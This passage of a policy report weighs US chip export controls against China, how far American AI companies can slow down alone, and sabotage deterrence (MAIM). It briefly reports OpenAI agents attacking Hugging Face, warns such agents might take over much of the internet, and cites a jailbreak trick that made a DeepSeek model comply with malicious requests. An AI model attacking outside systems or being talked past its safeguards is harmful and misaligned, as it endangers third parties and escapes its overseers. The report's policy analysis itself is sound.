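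The third premise is the weakest. Apart from OpenAI's partial pause in August, American companies have used little of their current lead to slow down, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause. Trump treats the lead as something to protect, and could treat a longer one the same way.

In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, new models bring sudden jumps in ability, and businesses adopt them quickly. Anthropic says this would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but the scenario includes no slowdown and no rule that makes an American company wait.

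Controls may even speed up American development, because when Nvidia can't sell to Chinese customers, it can sell to others, many of them American. Its interim chief executive said in November that demand for its newest chips was so high that the rule on renting would not reduce total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Some of the extra lead would then come from the United States moving faster, which leaves less time to make its AI safe.

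Some evidence supports the third premise. Amodei called for pacing four months after Anthropic published its scenarios, and a longer lead would make the legal limits he has since proposed easier to defend. But those limits are only proposals so far. A government that restricts chips for safety should also set legal limits on its own companies, because otherwise it is relying on them to slow down voluntarily.

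Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these controls. Khawam notes that AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that want these chips, while chipmakers profit from selling to them. Nvidia's arguments against controls deserve the same suspicion.

If controls delay a Chinese model by several months, hospitals and banks have longer to prepare for it, even without American restraint. Chinese models tend to have weaker safeguards than American ones, and their makers often publish the weights. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers published any safety test results.

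This benefit could shrink over time. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan named limited access to compute as one reason China focuses on making models more efficient. More efficient models need fewer chips, which also makes them cheaper for criminals to run.

### China's own chip industry

Critics say chip controls help Huawei. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because a ban pushes China to make its own and gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, also argues that restrictions build up Chinese rivals, and wants Congress to pass the defence bill without the chip measures.

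Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began. Chinese statements support this. Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January that buying Nvidia chips would not make the country less determined to develop its own, and that it was importing chips "to catch up better".

By holding back imports of the H200, Beijing acted as if American chips would slow China's domestic industry, as Sacks believes they would. But Washington can't keep China dependent just by offering to sell chips, because Beijing can refuse them.

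The objection is stronger against chip controls than against equipment controls. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Banning the chips but not the machines would be the worst combination. Equipment controls do encourage China to build its own machines, and Huawei has reportedly tested a prototype that uses extreme ultraviolet light. CSIS warns that China could also develop powerful AI another way, using new kinds of chips or methods that need less compute.

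How much this matters depends on when AI becomes most dangerous. If that happens around 2028, as Anthropic expects, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the late 2030s will have caught up too late to affect it. If it takes 15 years, controls might leave the United States facing a rival that no longer needs its chips.

### Hostility and rare earths

China regards the controls as an attack on its development. After the November rule, its foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry said the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures. Chen Hong of East China Normal University thought the rule was hasty and heavily influenced by domestic politics and rivalry between American departments. This seems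 partly right, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and the Commerce Department then issued it.

Even so, the rule didn't stop the Shenzhen summit three days later or the understanding on military AI. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. That patience may not last if the three bills pass.

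China's most powerful response is to withhold minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment, and is similarly dominant in rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial uses. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to earlier chip controls. Chinese export controls also helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

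Both countries then agreed a truce. In November 2026, despite the new chip rule, China extended its pause on the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. A separate pause on further rare-earth controls expires on 10 January. Both pauses end before data centres need their new licences, so Beijing can wait to see whether Congress passes the bills and how strictly the United States enforces its rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further on chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

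China can't directly get the compute it lacks by retaliating, but it can persuade the United States to lift the controls. A government that wants the controls to last should therefore find other sources of these minerals first. It should also concentrate on the controls that matter most for frontier AI, because each new control gives Beijing another reason to respond.

### Chips in a negotiation

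Controls can give the United States something to trade. It could offer better chips in exchange for Chinese limits on dangerous AI. Anthropic believes a long lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety.

Others think that tighter controls use up American leverage. Before the November rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that leaving rented compute open might serve a strategic purpose, because it let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American cloud companies and kept a threat in reserve. Washington has now carried out that threat. It could still use the licences as leverage, but it will see less if Chinese companies move their work to chips in China.

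Leverage also depends on offering something the other side wants. The H200s in Hong Kong are a discouraging example. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing was refusing them as a negotiating tactic, presumably to get better chips. Blackwell chips would be more attractive, but they would also shorten the American lead more. Selling them would make sense only if China gave a great deal in return and the United States could check that it kept its word.

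Trump has suggested letting Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips after newer designs overtake them, perhaps in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law this month, he couldn't offer them before the middle of 2028 unless Congress changed the law. That would keep him from trading export controls for soybean or aircraft orders, but would also make it harder to trade them for limits on AI.

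## Deciding how far one side can slow down alone

People who want American companies to use some of their lead to be more cautious disagree about how much of it the companies can give up. A lot depends on what the companies would slow down.

### Four kinds of slowdown

A government could cap research compute, meaning the chips a company uses to build new models. The company could still use its other chips to serve customers or study safety. A cap slows all frontier research, giving everyone more time to prepare for each new model.

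A narrower option is to limit how much AI helps build its successor. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help explained much of the change. This limit leaves people free to do research, but is meant to stop AI from speeding it up so much that they can't follow it.

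Companies can also delay releasing a finished model. This gives hospitals and banks time to prepare, but the company's AI keeps getting more capable in the meantime, so ChinaTalk doesn't count the delay as pacing. A delay also wouldn't have prevented the July break-in.

The most drastic option is a halt, where a company or country stops training more capable models. If the rival continues at the same speed, the side that halts loses a month of its lead for every month the halt lasts.

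### When a leader can afford full caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

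A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, which they call Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then has about an *s* − Δ chance of working, so winning is worth about that much to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*.

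If the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/*e*, its advantage divided by the enmity, the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. The leader therefore chooses that level, and can be completely safe once its advantage is at least as large as the enmity. With an advantage of 0.25, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent at an enmity of 1, 50 per cent at 0.5, and zero at 0.25.

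The advantage is the leader's lead divided by the most time a team could gain by dropping every precaution. For example, if that time is 12 months, a nine-month lead is an advantage of 0.75. If enmity is also 0.75 or lower, the leader can take all 12 months of precautions, even though that is longer than its lead. The follower could win only by skipping more than three quarters of its own precautions, and it would rather let the leader finish safely.

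This restraint works only if the follower believes the danger is real. A Chinese company that thinks accidents are unlikely has no reason to hold back, which is another argument for telling Chinese developers about misbehaviour in American models.

How far a company can slow down without falling behind depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, and American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Amodei said in the report on WPXI. A company acting alone can therefore slow down much less than the country as a whole can. If a law binds all American companies, the lead that matters is the one over China.

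The model also shows that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two completely hostile teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put that risk at zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. These figures assume that the teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains from dropping all precautions. Teams that know they are nearly level have the most reason to take fewer precautions. Public rankings of AI models put today's companies close to the case where every team's capability is known, which is the most dangerous of the three.

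### A budget of months

The race model leaves out copying, which is a large part of how China keeps up. In December 2026, ChinaTalk reported IFP's estimate of the effect. Past experience suggests that having 16 times as much compute should give the leading American companies a lead of about 13 months, but distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China. IFP based the distillation figure on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its own R1 model. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to what Epoch AI measures.

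These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose by cutting research compute. The estimate is this report's illustration, not IFP's or ChinaTalk's. It assumes that the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so every doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. A ratio of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds 3.25 months, and each halving of American research compute shortens the lead by 3.25 months.

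| American research compute | Lead if China couldn't copy | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Three quarters | 11.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None |

On these assumptions, the United States could halve its research compute and stay ahead, but it would not stay ahead if it halved it again. The first cuts cause the least delay, and giving up a quarter of research compute would set it back by only about 1.3 months.

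Other estimates leave similar or less room to slow down. IFP's August report put the compute advantage at about 10 to 1 and the lead at about eight months, and cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add another seven. Applied to the 15-month total, the same method implies that each halving of the compute advantage shortens the lead by 4.5 months. Starting from the current eight months, one halving would leave 3.5 months and two would put the United States behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per halving. At the top of that range, a single halving would use up nearly all of an eight-month lead.

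The calculation also treats distillation as worth a fixed 6.5 months, but if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have less to copy. If distillation instead recovers half of whatever lead compute provides, one halving leaves a lead of about 4.9 months and two leave 3.25. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out what Chinese companies gain from stolen research, published ideas and training data that gets cheaper after a few months, so ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader is worth more than 6.5 months to them.

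The table is also based on a single cut, after which American research compute grows as fast as before. A fixed ceiling would reduce the American lead much more. If China's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would double about every nine months, and each doubling would take another 3.25 months off the lead. If the United States halved its research compute and then froze it there, it would have no lead left after nine months. A cap should therefore be a share of each company's compute rather than a fixed number of chips.

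Averages can also mislead, because the gap that Epoch AI measures has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. When the gap was smallest, one halving would have left less than a month. The calculation also relies on how AI has improved with compute in the past, and that relationship may change as AI does more of the research.

Stricter chip rules and better defences against copying can give the United States more time to slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that every 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the November rule blocks will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The delay to China's models would probably be shorter, because Chinese companies can still copy American ones.

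### Why delaying release may cost less

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If the leader slows down, the followers lose some of that help. Suppose following American companies speeds up Chinese developers by six months, and the American companies start holding each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers then get everything they copy six months later, so the real gap may hardly change. It might even widen, since the American companies can keep using the new models in their own research.

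There is good evidence that distillation speeds up a follower. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. American developers have nothing better to copy, so they must use slower and more expensive methods, such as training by trial and error.

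A release can help followers even if they can't copy the model, because it shows them what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that several other companies soon followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it, although little information about it was public.

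Recent events in China also support the argument. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, reports that Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American defences against distillation had improved. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. They also concern blocked copying and scarce chips, so they support the case for delaying releases only indirectly.

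A delay would at first make a seven-month gap look like about one month in public rankings, even if nothing had changed inside the companies. A government that judged the race by those rankings might panic and call off the delay. The companies would also lose some revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. IFP warns that a widening gap between a company's internal models and everyone else's could give that company too much power.

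Chinese companies could also learn to do without American models if releases are delayed for long. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has already banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of his reasons was that copying Claude could at best help ByteDance catch up and would hardly ever let it get ahead. China would still be short of chips, so its companies would probably be slower for several years. But the argument for delaying releases gets weaker as Chinese companies rely less on copying.

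### Forethought's case that America can afford it

Parrack's analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, considers a different kind of slowdown, in which companies would put less compute into research but keep selling AI as widely as before. Parrack thinks the United States can risk this because its main advantage is in compute, where it is years ahead, rather than in research, where it leads by a few months.

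Parrack first questions whether pacing would slow a company down. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, it could be as fast overall as rushing. This is plausible for OpenAI in 2026, but that is one company in a bad year, and a company that slows down can still have accidents.

Next, Parrack converts compute into research speed. A leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some work has to wait for earlier results. Parrack therefore estimates that, if both have equally capable AI, the American company does research only about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which implies that a company needs roughly four times the compute to do research twice as fast.

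Cutting research compute reduces speed by a proportionally smaller amount. If the American company halved its research compute, its speed would fall by about 30 per cent, and it would still be about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. It could match the Chinese company's speed with 29 per cent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack suggests it could instead use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company does, and extend its lead while slowing down.

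Parrack's calculation sounds more optimistic than the budget above, but it is about speed from a given starting point, while the budget estimates how large a lead each level of compute can support in the long run. A company that is still faster than its rival doesn't fall behind straight away, but its lead can gradually shrink if the rival also copies its work.

Even if research speeds became equal, the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China. If China put half its compute into research and a single American project matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for other work. If four American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

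Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies stay divided. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* examined this case and still forecast a modest American lead, with 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute in the leading American company and 10 per cent in a single Chinese project. But by the logarithmic rule, a ratio of only 1.5 or 2 to 1 gives a lead of two or three months before accounting for any copying, which would leave almost no time for a slowdown. The forecast probably overstated China's share, since a national ratio of 9 to 1 means that all Chinese compute together is at most 10 per cent of the world's.

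Another danger is that export controls might fail during a US slowdown. This would be a serious problem in a long slowdown, because China's compute would grow faster than planned. It would matter less in a short one, because new data centres take time to build and American companies would still have the chips they had moved away from research.

The United States might also misjudge the gap and lose its lead by accident. Parrack's point about quantity is a partial answer, because nine times as many AI workers would be very useful in most of the economy and in much of cyber defence. But having more workers helps only if many good systems can make up for not having the best one. It won't be enough if a slightly better model can break into anything that a weaker one defends.

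### What Amodei proposes and what Anthropic has done

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a three-step plan. AI companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, which is key to checking whether anyone is slowing down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because antitrust law makes some of this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in this order.

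Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers now need to study. Today's models are much more useful for this. Developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability and used that time well. He also worries that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet.

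Amodei wants a year or two of extra time, but he says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept its present speed, the United States couldn't get all that time by acting alone. It would need a longer lead, some form of agreement, or a slowdown by Chinese companies because they had less to copy.

Anthropic has taken a much smaller first step by delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities. It moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to improve its alignment work and the protection of its weights, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Mynavi News' Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has moved dozens of technical staff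 to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but the actual loss is probably smaller. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that pretraining will use only 7 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67 per cent in early 2024. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with later stages of training while it waits.

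Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for security and safety work if Anthropic judges that to be safe. Amodei wants a federal law that requires a wait of about 60 to 90 days for any frontier model much more capable than earlier ones and lets a government agency extend the wait.

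When a company waits before using a new model, the time it loses depends on how much the model would have sped up its research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that research would go 20 per cent faster with the new model than with the old one. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 75 days with the new model, so it loses 15 days. Three such waits in a year would set it back a month and a half. If the new model would double the speed of research, a single 90-day wait would set the company back 45 days.

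A waiting period is therefore fairly well targeted. It sacrifices little progress while AI improves gradually and much more when AI is about to speed up its own development, which is when people most need time to examine it. But a company could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of which counts as a big step. To prevent this, the law would have to measure progress from the last full wait rather than from the last version.

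IFP prefers a trigger to a standing limit. A government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and at what point they become so. A company that crossed that threshold would have reason to move compute and staff from that research into safety, defences or new uses of AI. IFP doesn't think it is time for this yet, but wants CAISI to write the guidelines now. Progress could still be much faster under this scheme than it is today.

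### "Every month counts"

The White House's main argument against American companies slowing down is that Chinese ones might not, and an authoritarian government could then end up with the most powerful technology in history. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

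The risk of falling behind deserves to be taken seriously because cyber power may depend on having the best model. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a scenario in which China has a big lead and uses AI to break into American banks and wipe out people's savings. The United States might have no good way to retaliate, because the same AI would protect China. Noahpinion also shares Anthropic's view that a clear American lead would make Beijing more cooperative, so even people who want a deal should protect that lead.

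The argument gets stronger as AI speeds up its own development. When progress is fast, a gap of a few months can mean a very large difference in ability. A country that gave up its lead just before such a period might never get it back.

Sacks's conclusion still doesn't follow. If every month of lead counts, so does every month that China gains by copying a model released too early. An accident that stops a company's work for two months shortens the lead as much as a planned two-month delay. If rapid self-improvement makes AI much harder to control, reaching it first with poor safeguards may not be an advantage.

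Another problem is that no lead ever seems long enough. Qian reports that several people in Washington said they would be more comfortable with pacing if the United States were further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when asked how far. People point instead to other Chinese advantages, such as generating about twice as much electricity as the United States, although China's bottleneck is chips. They also point to Chinese researchers returning from America, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

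Qian is right that a government should say how large a lead it needs before it rejects a slowdown as too risky. Otherwise it can justify any speed by saying it needs a larger lead.

### Too little, and hard to check

Other critics think Amodei's version of pacing is much too weak. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposed law but doubts that it would stop a company that wanted to get around it. A company can write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and pass tests that are too easy. Zvi also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei suggests, and sees no good explanation for Amodei's confidence that Anthropic can build very powerful AI safely.

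The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay, with research slowed enough to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By any published estimate, the United States' lead is too short for it to do this alone. Anyone who thinks safe AI needs that much time should work for a coordinated pause and treat slowing down alone as a way to reduce some risks and gain a few months.

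The companies also have trouble trusting one another. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but fear being the only one to do it. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compared runaway AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction and said survival required coordination to slow down.

Anthropic's six-week delay shows why outsiders struggle to verify a unilateral slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Anthropic still released its products on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It alone decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait.

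These complaints are fair, but Anthropic very likely did delay something, because a false claim of delay in its prospectus could get it into legal trouble. METR's staff inside the company could confirm the dates and check how Anthropic uses new models. Until an evaluator publishes such a check, other companies and governments should give Anthropic only partial credit.

A legal limit would help with both problems, since it would bind every American company and could give inspectors real powers. But it has to limit something inspectors can measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Compute use and the length of a waiting period are easier to check than a model's ability, so they are a better basis for a first law.

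### When to stop slowing down

A government should decide what would end a slowdown before starting one. Otherwise, any impressive Chinese model could cause a panic. For example, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, slightly above the 83.8 per cent it reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But CyberGym tests only one skill, and Noahpinion notes that Mythos was still comfortably ahead on other tests.

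The clearest reason to end a unilateral slowdown would be a real fall in the American lead below a minimum the government had set in advance. Three months might be a reasonable minimum, since any measurement of the lead is partly out of date and research takes time to regain speed. The government would have to compare Chinese models with the best ones inside American companies, because public rankings are misleading when companies delay releases. CAISI could make this comparison if companies gave it access to their unreleased models.

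Chinese progress that copying can't explain would be another strong sign against a delay. If American companies held back their models for six months and Chinese ones kept improving at the usual rate, the main argument that a delay would lose little ground to China would be wrong. So far, the missed date for GLM-5.5 supports that argument. Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could come as late as the middle of 2027. If it arrives much earlier and performs very well, American officials should reconsider delaying.

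Changes in compute give earlier warning than changes in models. The most serious change would be a decision by Beijing to pool the country's chips in one project. Success with Chinese chips would also matter, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to leading Western performance. Officials should also watch how many licences the Commerce Department grants to overseas data centres after 17 February, since granting many would restore much of the compute the new rule is meant to remove.

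A theft of model weights is harder to respond to. If the company that lost them raced to build a better model without fixing its security, the thief could steal that one too. The company should keep its most sensitive work on hold until it has fixed the weakness, while other American companies carry on.

A slowdown should also end if it has achieved its purpose or isn't helping. If a company delays training to improve its safeguards, evaluators should be able to tell after a few months whether the safeguards are better. If they are good enough, the company can go ahead with training. If the staff and compute have quietly gone back to making models more capable, the delay reduces the lead without improving safety, and the government should either enforce it properly or end it.

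Some slowdowns are easier to reverse than others. A company that has moved chips from research to customers can move many of them back fairly quickly, and one that has delayed a release can publish the model the next day. Restarting after a long halt would be slower, especially if researchers had left or the company had cancelled orders for new data centres. When nobody knows the size of the lead to within a few months, there is good reason to start with caps, waiting periods and release delays, because they are easier to undo.

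## Deterring a dangerous project by threatening sabotage

A country that slows down alone restrains only its own companies. To hold back a rival without an agreement, it could threaten to damage any project it considers too dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the best-known version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

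### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would want to stop a rival that is close to building superintelligence, for two reasons. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it could use the AI to invent weapons that let it dominate everyone else, for example by finding every nuclear submarine or stopping every missile. If the rival loses control, the AI could threaten all countries.

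They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that either country would get so far ahead, since China is only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. If AI progress became ten times faster, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of progress at the old pace.

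A worried state could respond in steps, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as a ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows or spoils a project without an obvious attack.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

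They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A state that expects its rivals to stop any bid for dominance before it succeeds has little reason to start one.

### Keeping AI projects vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this standoff to stay stable by itself. They want governments to tell one another how they would escalate and which projects would provoke sabotage, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities and keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which may not respond to threats. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots.

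Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, so they propose that states agree not to bury or fortify their biggest data centres. Their reasoning is similar to that behind the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. They would protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, but think trying to keep out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies.

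Threatening sabotage conflicts with the case for much stronger security. Security that keeps out Chinese spies protects a company's lead, but also makes it harder for China to check on the company or quietly stop a project.

### A forecast, or a policy?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the proposal mixes a description with a recommendation. The description is that states will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, so MAIM already exists. The recommendation is that governments accept this situation and work to preserve it.

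The description is hard to test, because successful covert sabotage would stay secret. But deterrence depends on threats that the other side knows about, and there is little sign of those. David Abecassis asked in 2025 why neither country had gone beyond export controls, in *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that gives his own view and not the institute's. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead and that Chinese experts see no decisive defeat approaching.

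MAIM is therefore better understood as a forecast of what governments would do if they became frightened enough. History gives it some support. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and China still got the bomb.

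Even a government that would never sabotage anyone should prepare for attacks on its own data centres in case the forecast of sabotage is right. Threatening others needs more justification, because it makes sense only if the threats would restrain them.

### A line that rivals can see

Deterrence means persuading somebody not to do something by making the consequences outweigh the benefits. This works only if the other side knows what it must not do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, such as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

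Abecassis thinks this line comes dangerously late, since a recursion might be the last step before superintelligence. A company can also easily approach the line gradually without starting anything that looks like a weapons project, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Governments could clarify their limits through talks, and if the talks failed, a government could use a small act of sabotage to signal that a project had gone too far.

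The comparison doesn't fit AI research very well because a national blackout is an obvious event, while automation happens gradually. Suppose each new model makes research 15 per cent faster than the last one. Five models would double the speed and 17 would make it more than ten times as fast, yet no single release would be an obvious provocation. METR's estimate that AI already explains much of Anthropic's faster progress suggests that this gradual automation has begun.

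### Seeing it in time

A threat also fails if nobody notices the project until it has succeeded. Jason Ross Arnold makes this the main objection to MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had found more efficient methods.

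Arnold also expects the work to be spread over too many companies and sites for intelligence agencies to watch. Spying is also provocative, because a spy who can check a rival's progress can also steal what the rival has learned.

Views differ on how long a state would have to react. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion could succeed within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. But a state needs time to detect the recursion, convince its leaders and try milder measures first, so even a few months could be tight. In July 2026, OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign government would usually know less than the company does.

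False alarms may be an even bigger problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, so almost three quarters of its alarms would be false. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but much less so if it leads to an attack.

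Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis sees this as circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it needs inspections to detect. It could threaten targets that are easier to see, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that rivals might accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake. They might, but a state with something to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

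### The ability and the will to carry out the threat

Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that states can disable a rival's AI project. Frontier training happens in a few enormous data centres, and no one can currently defend those above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long.

Critics expect sabotage to cause only delays, because developers can restart from an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them.

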